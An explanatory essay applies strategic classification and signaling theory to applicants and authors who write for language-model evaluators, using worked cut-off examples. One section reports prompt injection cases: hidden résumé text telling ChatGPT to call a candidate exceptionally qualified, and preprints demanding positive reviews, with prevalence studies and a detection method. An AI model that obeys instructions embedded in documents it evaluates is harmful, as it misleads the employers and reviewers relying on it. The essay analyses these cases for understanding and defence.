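# Strategic classification and applicants who write for AI evaluators

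## Applicants who write what the evaluator reads

Strategic classification, a field between machine learning and game theory, is the study of scoring people who can change the information that the score depends on. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its name. Performative prediction is a later, more general theory that covers any model whose use changes the data it is applied to, such as a traffic forecast that leads drivers to take another road. Both theories apply wherever scores are used to allocate something scarce, such as loans, school places, jobs or slots at a scientific conference. The evaluator sets the scoring rule and acts on the scores. The applicant is the person being scored, who in the cases below also writes the text that the evaluator scores.

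Suppose a bookkeeper is applying for a job at a mid-sized firm with a résumé that includes the line "Helped with month-end and AR" (accounts receivable, the money customers owe). The bookkeeper pastes the résumé and the job advertisement into a chatbot and asks for a version that fits the job better. The new version has stronger verbs and most of the advertisement's vocabulary. The firm has a few hundred applications and nobody with time to read them, so it gives them to another language model, together with the advertisement, and asks for a ranking. A person reads the top twenty. The new résumé may put the bookkeeper in that group, even though the bookkeeper's skills haven't changed.

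Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, cites data from the recruiting firm Ashby showing that recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021.

### Scores, judges and Goodhart's law

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes. In the simplest case, it takes a description of an applicant and returns either accept or reject. A scoring rule returns a number instead, and adding a cut-off turns it into a classifier. Evaluators traditionally build classifiers from labelled examples. They record how past applicants turned out and fit a function that predicts those outcomes from the application forms.

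A language-model judge, by contrast, is a general-purpose language model prompted to score, rank or accept text, and often nobody has fitted it to the evaluator's own past decisions. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, describes a review as a function of the model, the prompt and the submission, which means that the scoring rule is the model and the prompt together. The study's five prompts ranged from a bare request for a review to one that cast the model as a senior expert and gave it the venue's guidelines, and agreement with human reviewers varied a good deal from prompt to prompt. An employer who writes a prompt has set a scoring rule, and probably doesn't know what it rewards.

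Any such rule relies on a correlation, and applicants can break correlations. Hardt and colleagues give the example of children from homes with many books, who do better at school. The number of books therefore seems useful for an admissions office to ask about, but books are cheap, and parents who know that the number counts can fill the attic with books nobody will read. Presumably the number predicted success because reading at home led to both more books and better grades, and buying books in bulk doesn't make a household read more.

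This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording, which Hatzel and colleagues apply to AI reviews, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong as a law, because a measure can remain good as a target if it is hard to move, or if people can move it only by getting better at the job. The formal game between evaluator and applicant makes these conditions precise.

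In a made-up example, 40 of 100 applicants would do the job well. Of those 40, 32 send a polished cover letter, as do 6 of the other 60. An employer who interviews everyone with a polished letter meets 38 people, of whom 32 (84%) are good. If half of the remaining applicants in each group then use chatbots to polish their letters, the employer meets 69 people, of whom 36 (52%) are good. Once everybody has a polished letter, the figure is 40%, the same as choosing at random. Polished letters become less useful for choosing whom to interview, even though no applicant has become less able or lied. Daniel Chait, chief executive of the hiring-software company Greenhouse, described something close to the last stage to Fortune (2025), complaining that AI-tailored applications leave employers unable to tell applicants apart.

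The theory has two words for what applicants do in response to a rule. Manipulation, or gaming, is a change to the submission that raises the score without changing the quality that the evaluator wants to measure. Improvement raises the score by raising that quality: the bookkeeper takes a course in tax accounting, learns something, and adds it to the résumé. (Hardt and colleagues reserve "gaming" for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. Here it includes lying.)

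### Four things an applicant can do to a text

A chatbot can change an applicant's text, but it can't make the applicant better qualified, which takes months. "Manipulation" is too broad a term for the results of changing the text.

An applicant can clarify by stating true facts more clearly. A bookkeeper might change "Helped with month-end and AR" to "closed the monthly accounts for two offices and chased unpaid invoices". If the new line is true, the employer learns something from it. The employer can also check it more easily, because a former manager could confirm "two offices" but hardly "helped". Clarifying used to take time and some writing skill, but now it takes little more than supplying the facts. On a strict reading of the definition, it counts as manipulation, because the bookkeeper is no better at the work. But it tends to make the ranking more accurate, and no sensible employer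 would want to stop it. The conflict with the definition mostly goes away in peer review, where the text is part of what the reviewer judges, so a clearer paper is to that extent better.

Restyling changes the wording to whatever the judge scores highly and leaves the facts alone. The same line becomes "spearheaded end-to-end financial close processes". This takes almost no effort, and because the text makes no new claim, the employer has nothing to check and learns nothing new about the bookkeeper. Restyling can even destroy information. A well-written letter used to be some evidence that its author could write, or at least cared enough to try, but it stops being evidence when anyone can have one.

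The same edit can clarify an application for one reader and only restyle it for another. College Recruiter's *The new arms race*, a job board's guide to AI in applications, advises candidates to use the employer's own term for a skill, such as "Python data analysis", where they might have named the software libraries they use. This helps a recruiter who has never heard of those libraries. But if the evaluator is a language model that already links the libraries to data analysis, the change is restyling, and any rise in the score is a reward for matching words.

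Fabricating is adding false facts, such as a certificate the bookkeeper never earned or a 30% fall in late payments that nobody measured. It can be accidental, since a chatbot may supply a plausible percentage and the applicant may fail to remove it. Adding a false claim is easy, but the applicant risks getting caught, and that risk depends on how closely the evaluator checks. College Recruiter lists background checks, reference calls, skills tests and trial projects as ways to expose invented titles and employers. These take money and time, so an employer has reason to save them for finalists, and by then the false claim has already helped the applicant become one. Peer reviewers are even less able to check, as they can seldom rerun an experiment. An evaluator who believes a fabrication knows less than before. Hatzel and colleagues also separate fabrication from other edits. Two of their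 three editing modes permit only changes that keep a paper's content intact, such as simplifying a sentence, while the "adversarial" mode also permits invented evidence and better results. They group clarifying with restyling, which suits an experiment on scores but hides the difference that matters to an evaluator.

Finally, an applicant can address instructions to the model, usually in text that a human reader won't notice. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text and does not reliably distinguish them, so it may follow an instruction inside the document. Such an instruction carries no information about the applicant's quality. Writing one takes almost no effort, but discovery can mean rejection. An evaluator who thinks to check can do so fairly easily by comparing the text that software extracts from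 the file with the page that a person sees.

These changes usually occur together. In response to one request, a chatbot can clarify, restyle and fabricate material in the same paragraph, and the judge gives the paragraph one score that covers all three.

### How many applicants write with AI, and how many employers screen with it

Estimates of the share of applicants who use AI run from under a fifth to three quarters, largely because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. The most useful estimate is in Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025). The research firm surveyed 3,290 candidates at the end of 2024, and 39% had used AI somewhere in the application. Of those, 54% had generated text for a résumé and 50% for a cover letter, or about one in five of all candidates for each.

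Later surveys found higher numbers, though none used Gartner's question. In December 2025, SurveyMonkey asked 2,901 US adults what they would use AI for when applying for a job; 37% said improving a résumé and 30% said writing a cover letter. These figures measure intentions, and the online panel was not a random sample. A May 2026 poll by CNBC (2026) and SurveyMonkey found that 34% of students were using AI to write, edit or review résumés, and 31% were using it for cover letters.

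The highest estimate, from the Fortune article that quotes Chait, is that three in four US job seekers "polish" applications with AI, which could mean only checking the spelling. The lowest is from *Gen AI Meets Gen Z* (2026), by the recruitment company PeopleScout, which found that fewer than one in five used generative AI at any point in their search. Its respondents had all changed jobs in the past year, so it leaves out everyone who was still looking. A reasonable guess is that a third of applicants use AI to help with their résumés, though that could easily be too low by now.

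The best-documented figure for employers' use of AI in recruiting is well below those in the headlines. In December 2025 SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel (1,908 people according to the report's text, 1,722 according to its note on method). Of those surveyed, 39% worked in organisations that use AI in human resources, and 27% in organisations that use it for recruiting. Screening and matching résumés is among the most common recruiting uses SHRM lists, along with writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews, so the share that screens with AI must be somewhat under 27%. But these figures don't account for how many applications each employer receives. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% use AI in human resources, and large employers attract more applications, so the share of applications screened by AI is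 probably higher than the share of employers that screen with it.

*Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (The Star, 2025), a syndicated New York Times story, cites a World Economic Forum figure that roughly 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank résumés. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 27% figure unless it includes the keyword filters that recruiting software has had for years.

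Employers who use AI also do not necessarily let it decide which candidates advance. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools. Nearly 80% of the hiring managers used AI, but only 19% said it screens out some candidates under rules set by people, and 6% said it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (late November 2026) instead describes AI filtering as rejecting the vast majority of applications.

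Applicants respond to the screening they expect, whether or not it happens. Gartner found that 52% of candidates believe AI screens their applications, and that belief is enough reason for them to write for an AI evaluator.

### Text hidden for AI readers

In 2025 Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, was reviewing applications for an engineering job when a formatting change revealed a hidden instruction for ChatGPT to report that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified. The applicant, 23-year-old Tom Oliver, told the New York Times that he got the idea from TikTok and that there was nothing wrong with it, because no human was going to review the résumé and "you just need that first chance". He did not get the job. Another applicant, whom the newspaper did not name, got one interview from about 60 ordinary applications, then six from about 30 with hidden prompts. The difference is large,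 but the evidence is weak because she changed résumés partway through her job search and nobody sent both versions to the same employers.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ for prompt injections. Their detector flagged 2,030, about 1%. They call this a lower bound, but they found in a manual check that about one in seven flags was a false alarm, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

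More than 90% of the hidden passages only listed skills or described experience, with no instructions to the model. Applicants could have put these keywords and claims, true or false, in the visible text. The trick predates language-model screening, and 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés already contained hidden text between 2019 and 2023. Only about 140 of the résumés, fewer than one in a thousand, contained instructions to the model.

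In the longer-running of the two datasets, the share of applications with hidden text peaked at about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Kingery (2026) reports in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University's account of the study, that the number of such applications rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. These findings can both be true because the total volume of applications grew so much. Kingery adds that some applicants may have used a template without knowing what was in it, and that, for ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether the hidden text worked.

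Greenhouse's estimate for early 2025 was also 1%. ManpowerGroup, the largest US staffing firm, told the New York Times that it finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI. Harmless leftovers from templates and file conversion don't seem enough to explain the gap. The first pass of Zhang and colleagues' detector, which looked only for hidden text, flagged about 2%.

The peer-review case became public in July 2025, when Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden prompts in 17 preprints, papers that authors post before formal review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched again and found 18. Ten demanded a positive review, three asked for acceptance, two did both, and three supplied an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and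 trivial weaknesses to mention. The real number may be higher, because authors can include the prompt in the copy sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the prompt as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence, and the wording of the prompts supports Lin. An instruction that didn't benefit the author, such as one to review a completely different paper, would work just as well as a trap, but the prompts Lin found all favoured the author.

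Reviewers use language models, both with and without permission. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave every paper submitted to its 2026 meeting an AI-written review, without a score, alongside the human ones. ICML, a machine-learning conference, let some reviewers use language models and had others agree not to. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers with a stake in those papers had broken that agreement.

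ICML allows authors to use AI help with writing, holds them responsible for any misconduct in what they submit, and forbids prompt injection. It also lists prompt injection among the abuses behind its "cascading desk rejections", in which authors can have their other submissions rejected without review. Authors may clarify and restyle their papers freely, but they risk punishment if they fabricate content or instruct the model. Restyling is the only one of these changes that gives the evaluator no information and still breaks no rule.

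## The basic game: a published rule and applicants who respond

An employer who expects applicants to restyle their applications can compensate by requiring a higher score. How much higher depends on how hard it is for applicants to raise their scores. Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between Jury, the evaluator, and Contestant, who represents all the applicants.

### Jury and Contestant

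The game starts with a set of possible applications. A "true classifier", h, gives each application x the label +1 if the applicant behind it is qualified and −1 if not. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier, f. Contestant sees f and may then replace each application x with a different one, Δ(x), at a cost of c(x, Δ(x)). Both players know the cost function c.

Jury's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), which is the share of applicants Jury classifies correctly. The true label h(x) depends on the original application, while Jury's verdict f(Δ(x)) depends on the altered one, so Contestant can manipulate the verdict but cannot make anyone better qualified.

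Contestant's payoff is f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)), averaged over all applicants. Turning a rejection into an acceptance raises f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. Applicants who would pass anyway change nothing. Those who would fail switch to the lowest-cost application that passes if its cost is less than 2. If its cost is more than 2, they change nothing, because f is −1 for every rejected application, however close it is to passing.

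A game in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Committing helps Jury, who can choose a rule that would be wrong for honest applicants but works once everyone has responded to it. Hardt and colleagues call the highest accuracy Jury can reach this way the "strategic maximum", and it can be well below 100%. If unqualified applicants are as able and willing as qualified ones to produce any given application, no rule will tell them apart.

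In a second version of the game, Jury knows the costs but not h, and has to learn from labelled examples, as an employer with records of past hires would.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Quality, q, is uniform between 0 and 1, and applicants with q of at least 0.5 are qualified. An honest application gets a score equal to q. Acceptance is worth 1 (rather than 2, as above), and each extra unit of score reduces the applicant's payoff by k. No applicant will raise their score by more than 1/k, which we call their reach. With k = 5, the reach is 0.2.

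Suppose the employer wants everyone above 0.5 and sets the cut-off at 0.5. Applicants between 0.3 and 0.5 can all afford to climb to it, so the employer admits everyone above 0.3 and gets 20% of the applicants wrong. With a cut-off of 0.7, an applicant at 0.5 can only just afford to reach it and nobody below 0.5 can. The employer admits exactly the qualified applicants, and the strategic maximum is 100%. (At exactly 0.5 the cost equals the gain, so assume that these applicants bother.)

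More generally, the right cut-off is 0.5 + 1/k, provided that the scale goes that high, which it won't if rewriting is easy enough. The inflated scores don't fool the employer. But qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 now have to rewrite their applications to get places that they would have got without rewriting if everyone had applied honestly.

The scores themselves end up looking odd. A fifth of all applicants score exactly 0.7, and nobody scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

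### Why one cut-off can be enough

A real application has many features, so the number of possible rules is enormous. Hardt and colleagues proved that this needn't matter if costs are "separable", which means that c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. Here c₁ assigns a number to the application someone has, c₂ assigns a number to the one they want, and the cost of changing is the difference, or zero if the difference is negative. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs as much as 50 books, and going down is free. The costs in the worked example are also separable.

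Under any rule, however complicated, some passing application takes the least effort to produce. An applicant who can manage any passing application can manage that one, so only the effort it takes affects who gets in. Jury therefore does no worse with a simpler rule that accepts every application requiring at least that much effort. This means Jury only has to find the best effort threshold, a single number, instead of searching through all possible rules.

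This is easy to do with data. Given m labelled examples, the algorithm tries at most m + 1 cut-offs. For each one, it works out who would get in after responding and counts the mistakes, then it keeps the cut-off with the fewest. With enough examples, the result is very probably close to the strategic maximum, even when h is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021) use the VC dimension to explain why this is easy. The VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a family of rules is, and so of how many examples it takes to choose among them. Their version counts the outcomes after applicants have responded, and under separable costs it is never more than 2, whatever family of rules the evaluator starts with.

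The resulting rule is a cut-off on the cost function, so an employer who followed the theory would reward whatever is hard to fake. A professional licence that the employer can look up would count for a lot, and the word "spearheaded" would count for nothing. This seems like good advice even for an employer who doesn't plan to estimate a cost function.

### Why the general problem is hard

Separability fails when the cost depends on the particular pair of applications. A bookkeeper can easily pass for an accounts manager and a nurse for a care coordinator, but the bookkeeper would struggle to pass for a care coordinator, and the nurse for an accounts manager. Assigning fixed values to each application can't reproduce that pattern.

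Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, finding a rule very close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard. This means no algorithm can do it in a reasonable (polynomial) time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains NP-hard even if Jury knows every applicant's true label and the costs behave like ordinary distances.

The proof turns 3SAT, the logic puzzle of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions, into a hiring problem. Switching between any two different applications costs either 1.5 or 2.5. Acceptance is worth 2, so applicants will make a switch that costs 1.5 but not one that costs 2.5. Whenever Jury accepts an application, everyone who can switch to it for 1.5 gets in too, including any applicants Jury would rather reject. Hardt and colleagues set the costs so that Jury can do clearly better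 than by rejecting everybody only if the puzzle has a solution.

This worst-case result rules out only near-perfect answers. In an intermediate case, applicants have several routes to the same application, such as writing it themselves or paying a service, and choose the one with the lowest cost. If each route has separable costs, a version of the algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of routes.

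I suspect few employers will run into the computational limit. The worked example's assumptions are a more practical worry, because the cut-off of 0.7 is right only if applicants know the rule, the employer knows k, everybody responds exactly, and no applicant's choice affects anyone else.

### When applicants have to guess the rule

Jury publishes f, but an employer who prompts a language model has no formula to publish and may not want to share the prompt. Applicants can still get some idea of the rule by asking a chatbot to score their drafts against the job advertisement. This works better the more closely the chatbot's scores track those of the employer's model.

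*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) recounts a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues that gives some sense of how people respond when they can and can't see a formula. The experimenters built an app that imitated the ones lenders use to judge borrowers by their phone data, and rewarded participants if it classified them as having high incomes. Participants who could see the formula's weights mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, though by very different amounts. Those who couldn't often moved in the wrong direction. Hiding a rule evidently makes people worse at gaming it, but that doesn't settle whether evaluators should rely on secrecy.

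### When the employer misjudges the cost

In the worked example, a small mistake about costs does little harm. If the reach is 0.22 instead of 0.2, a cut-off of 0.7 lets in everyone above 0.48, and the employer misclassifies 2% of applicants.

But that depends on quality being evenly spread. Suppose every unqualified applicant is at 0.49 and every qualified one at 0.51. A cut-off of 0.7 separates them perfectly if their reach is 0.2, but it admits everyone if their reach is 0.22 and no one if it is 0.18. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves more generally that, for any two different cost functions of the type it studies, there is some population on which a rule that is perfect under one does no better than guessing under the other.

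Their remedy is to list all the plausible costs and choose the rule whose worst result across the list is least bad. If the reach in the original example could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, this again gives a cut-off of 0.7, now with an error rate of up to 10%. An evaluator who makes many rounds of decisions could instead learn the costs by watching how applicants respond, as several earlier papers propose, but would make mistakes while learning. Costs that keep falling, as the cost of writing has, would be harder to learn.

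An experiment by Hardt and colleagues is more encouraging. They used 7,076 user tips, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing places. They gave their algorithm only rough guesses at how hard it would be for spammers to change each feature, then simulated spammers for whom the difficulty differed from those guesses. The algorithm still beat a standard classifier that ignored gaming, even when there was only a little gaming. So a rough guess can be better than none, at least on that data, though no guarantee covers every population.

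### When responses are not exact

If applicants respond exactly, scores should pile up at the cut-off and leave a gap just below it, as they did at 0.7 in the worked example. Jagadeesan and colleagues, including Hardt, looked for this pattern in published data and mostly didn't find it. In 2003, many American lenders required a credit score of 620 for their best loans, but the distribution of scores was smooth at 620. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to buy just enough fake reviews to round up, but there was no significant jump at the rounding points.

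The number of students jumped at the pass marks on New York's school exit exams because teachers raised the scores of students who had narrowly failed. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012.

The credit data are weak evidence, since lenders use different cut-offs and consider other information, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge. The exams are stronger evidence because teachers knew the pass mark and could set the score precisely. They behaved just as the theory predicts. Job applicants have fine control over their wording, but they seldom know the cut-off, particularly if a recruiter reads only the top twenty. Because they don't know how high to aim, they have good reason to overshoot.

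The theory still fails if changes are harder for some applicants than for others, because that affects which applicants change but not how far they go. It also fails if applicants respond approximately, in the usual sense, because they would still never make a change that left them short of acceptance.

The assumption also affects which rule looks best. Suppose that, in the worked example, only a third of applicants game the rule, roughly the share who may be using AI on their résumés. A cut-off of 0.7 now wrongly rejects the honest applicants between 0.5 and 0.7, who are 13% of the total, while a cut-off of 0.5 gets only 7% wrong. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, assuming exact best response leads to the strictest cut-off of any model in a broad class, and therefore to the greatest burden on qualified applicants. They also showed that if even a few applicants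 never game, an evaluator who keeps refitting the cut-off to the latest data will never settle on one. When the cut-off is 0.7, the only applicants still scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 are honest and qualified, so refitting lowers the cut-off, which the others then exploit.

Their alternative is "noisy response", in which each applicant responds exactly, but to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Some overshoot and others fall short, which blurs the pile-up and the gap, so a stable cut-off exists again. The best cut-off is also less strict.

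Real mistakes may lean in one direction, though, as well as being random. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people how a relative should divide ten hours of preparation for a college application between items such as a résumé and a cover letter. Everyone saw how much each item counted. When the items counted equally, 35 of 52 people found the best division, compared with 6 of 48 when they counted unequally. The typical mistake was to spend too little time on the most important item. The best answer gave it eight hours, but on average people gave it about two hours too few when there were two items and about four hours too few when there were four items.

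Ebrahimi and colleagues show that clumsy gaming can hurt the employer, if qualified applicants misjudge the rule and fall short while unqualified ones overshoot. Their participants answered a hypothetical question in a five- or six-minute survey, so people with a job at stake might do better, as might people who leave the optimising to a chatbot.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds such biases into the game using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological theory of how people misjudge losses and probabilities. An evaluator who wrongly expects rational responses can raise the bar against gaming that never happens ("over-defence") or leave it too low for applicants who go further than a rational person would ("under-defence"). On six data sets, a classifier built for rational applicants lost between 5.5 and 8.4 percentage points of accuracy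 when it met simulated applicants with biases. A classifier built for biased applicants did much better, but the simulated behaviour came from the same theory as the classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how real applicants behave.

### When applicants affect one another

In the basic game, an applicant's payoff doesn't depend on what other applicants do. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, point out that if every parent bought an attic full of books, books would stop being cheap. Manipulation can also raise the risk for others, since one student who falsely claims to be top of the class may go unnoticed, but twenty from the same school will prompt an audit. Hossain and colleagues add a term to each applicant's payoff for the harm done by other people's manipulation. The evaluator then has to predict an equilibrium among the applicants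 as well as their responses to the rule. Under fairly strong conditions, including that any two applicants harm each other equally, there is exactly one such equilibrium and a computer can find it efficiently.

Applicants also copy one another. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models applicants who reshape their applications to resemble those of similar people who got in. Each applicant's response then depends on the successful examples they can see as well as on the rule. This seems realistic for someone who can't see the rule but can see a friend's successful résumé.

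Applicants affect one another mainly because places are limited. The bookkeeper needs to be in the top twenty, and no score guarantees that. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) studied this case in *Strategic ranking* and found that, when raising a score is equally hard for all applicants, they all make an effort but end up in the same order as they started. In the worked example, an employer with places for half of a large pool doesn't need to calculate the cut-off, because competition will push it to 0.7. A résumé-screening experiment by Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, is consistent with this. Self-promotional text that added no qualifications helped when few applicants used it and stopped helping when many did.

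The result depends on all applicants having the same reach. Suppose that half the applicants, at every level of quality, have a reach of 0.1 and the other half a reach of 0.3. With places for half the pool, the cut-off is still 0.7, but the employer now admits the better writers if their quality is at least 0.4 and the worse writers only if theirs is at least 0.6. The employer makes the wrong decision on 10% of applicants, and no other cut-off does better, even if the employer knows exactly how many applicants of each kind there are. With reaches of 0 and 0.4, the error rate rises to 20%.

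Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study the limiting case of this. In their model, an employer with a fixed number of places can observe credentials and work history, and can also ask for material that applicants are able to inflate, such as cover letters. Only the applicant knows how easily they can inflate it. As applicants differ more in this ability, the benefit of using the material shrinks towards zero, and the best policy approaches hiring on credentials and work history alone. This holds for every possible rule, including complicated ones that admit people by lottery, so a cleverer scoring formula can't restore the benefit.

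The result assumes that, among applicants with similar credentials, skill at inflating an application is unrelated to skill at the job. Qian and Yu note evidence that AI helps weaker writers and weaker applicants most, which would break that assumption, though the studies don't test it directly. Chatbots could also widen or narrow the differences in skill at inflating applications, which drive the result. If everyone has equally competent writing help, those differences could shrink.

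## What changes when rewriting is almost free

In the worked example, raising a score by one unit takes k units of effort, and the employer admits exactly the qualified applicants by setting the cut-off at 0.5 + 1/k. Chatbots have lowered k. Whether raising the cut-off still works as k approaches zero depends first on whether scores can keep rising.

If they can, a high enough cut-off works at any k above zero. With k = 0.01, the right cut-off is 100.5, even though honest applicants score between 0 and 1. Reaching it is just worthwhile for an applicant who starts at 0.5, but not for one who starts at 0.49.

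Now suppose the maximum score is 1. Once k is below 2, the employer needs a cut-off above 1, which no applicant can reach. The best it can do is require a perfect score, which some unqualified applicants can still reach by rewriting.

| k | Reach | Cut-off needed | Errors with no ceiling | Errors if scores stop at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0% | 17% |
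| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0% | 50% |

At k = 1 all applicants, good and bad, get the top score, so choosing by score is no better for the employer than choosing at random. Economists call this outcome pooling. In a separating equilibrium, good and bad applicants get different scores.

Applicants don't save anything when rewriting gets easier and the cut-off rises to match. Qualified applicants spend an average of 20% of the job's value on rewriting at k = 5, and more than 99% of it at k = 0.01 with no ceiling.

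### Why a signal has to cost good applicants less

The classic account of such contests is *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence. Unlike Jury, the employers in Spence's model don't commit to a rule. They pay each applicant what they expect that person to be worth, given what they can see, and they revise their expectations as they learn how earlier hires turned out. The market is in equilibrium when new hires keep confirming what employers already believe.

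Spence's example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Workers can buy an amount of education, y, which here teaches them nothing useful. It costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least y* of education is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1. Getting y* of education then raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't buy that much if y* is more than 1, and the more productive ones will if y* is less than 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups and makes the employers' belief correct.

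If education had been equally hard for both groups, they would all have made the same choice and employers would have learned nothing from it. The general condition, now known as single crossing, is that each further step up the scale must be harder for a worse applicant than for a better one.

This argument still holds when costs are low, as long as the ratio between the groups' costs stays the same. If education becomes ten times cheaper for everyone, the separating range shifts from 1–2 to 10–20, and the productive workers buy ten times as much education for the same total cost.

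Frankel and Kartik proved a general version of this in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026). They measure waste as the cost of signaling divided by the benefit of having your true quality recognised. If signaling costs fall by the same proportion for everyone, that ratio doesn't change. In a standard family of cases it equals β/(β + σ), where β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived quality and σ measures how steeply costs fall with actual quality. In the textbook case, β = σ = 1, so applicants lose half of the benefit to signaling costs.

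As σ approaches zero, they waste nearly all of it. Something similar happens in the worked example, where a better applicant's only advantage is a head start of at most one unit of score. That head start matters a lot when the cut-off is 0.7 and hardly at all when it is 100.5.

Spence also saw that gaps in the scale can stop education from separating the groups. If education comes only in amounts of 1 and 3, then 3 is too expensive for everybody and 1 is too cheap to tell the groups apart. A ceiling has the same effect when costs fall. If education became ten times cheaper but nobody could get more than 5 units, nobody could reach the separating range, which would then be 10 to 20.

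When rewriting is almost free, the result might be one of Spence's pooling equilibria, in which everybody gets the same education because employers would assume that anyone without it was less productive. Employers then learn nothing from it. Such an equilibrium can arise even when the education is equally hard for both groups of workers to get. A polished cover letter may already work this way, since employers learn little from it but think less of applicants who don't send one.

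### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses messages that are entirely free to send, now known as cheap talk. A sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the ranges get wider as their interests diverge.

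Suppose the firm has decided to hire the bookkeeper and only has to choose a grade between 0 and 1. The firm wants the grade to match the bookkeeper's skill, which is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. The bookkeeper wants a grade exactly 0.1 higher, because the work would be too hard above that. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the grade chosen and the grade it wants. The bookkeeper can then credibly say whether their skill is above or below 0.3, but nothing more precise. If the bookkeeper wanted a grade 0.25 above their skill, the firm would have no reason to believe anything they said.

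Getting hired in the first place is a harder case. *Issues in Communication Game* states that cheap talk can inform the receiver only if different types of sender want different responses, but every applicant wants to be accepted, however good they are. If some wording raised the chance of acceptance and took no effort, everyone would use it, and it would become uninformative. Economists call such messages babbling.

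The condition does hold for some of what applicants write. A bookkeeper who prefers part-time work has no reason to hide it from an employer that offers both part-time and full-time contracts, and authors who want knowledgeable reviewers will usually name their subject area honestly. These statements can stay just as informative when rewriting takes almost no effort.

Most applications fall between Spence's costly signals and cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this middle ground with a sender whose quality lies between 0 and 1 and whose lying cost rises with the size of the exaggeration. Almost everyone exaggerates in the equilibria that Kartik studies. The receiver knows this and discounts every claim, so an applicant who told the truth would seem worse than they are. "Helped with month-end" might be accurate, but among inflated résumés it suggests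 that the applicant did even less.

People near the top of the quality range can't exaggerate much further, so they make the same highest claims. This happens however hard it is to lie, though the pool grows as lying gets easier. The employer in the worked example avoids the problem at k = 2 or above only because it needs to sort people into two groups, whereas Kartik's receiver wants to know everyone's exact quality. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) showed that full separation becomes possible again when quality has no upper limit.

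This kind of separation depends on a receiver who discounts claims by the right amount. Kartik and colleagues note that inflated language deceives naive receivers. A language-model judge could well be naive in this way if it is prompted to rate how well a résumé fits the job, with no instruction to discount for exaggeration.

### When some applicants are better at gaming

So far applicants have differed only in quality. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) let them differ in two ways. One is their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and here means their honest score. The other is their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can raise their score above that. An evaluator who sees only the final score can't tell how much of it comes from each. When manipulation gets easier or the stakes rise, the score reveals more about gaming ability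 and less about the natural action.

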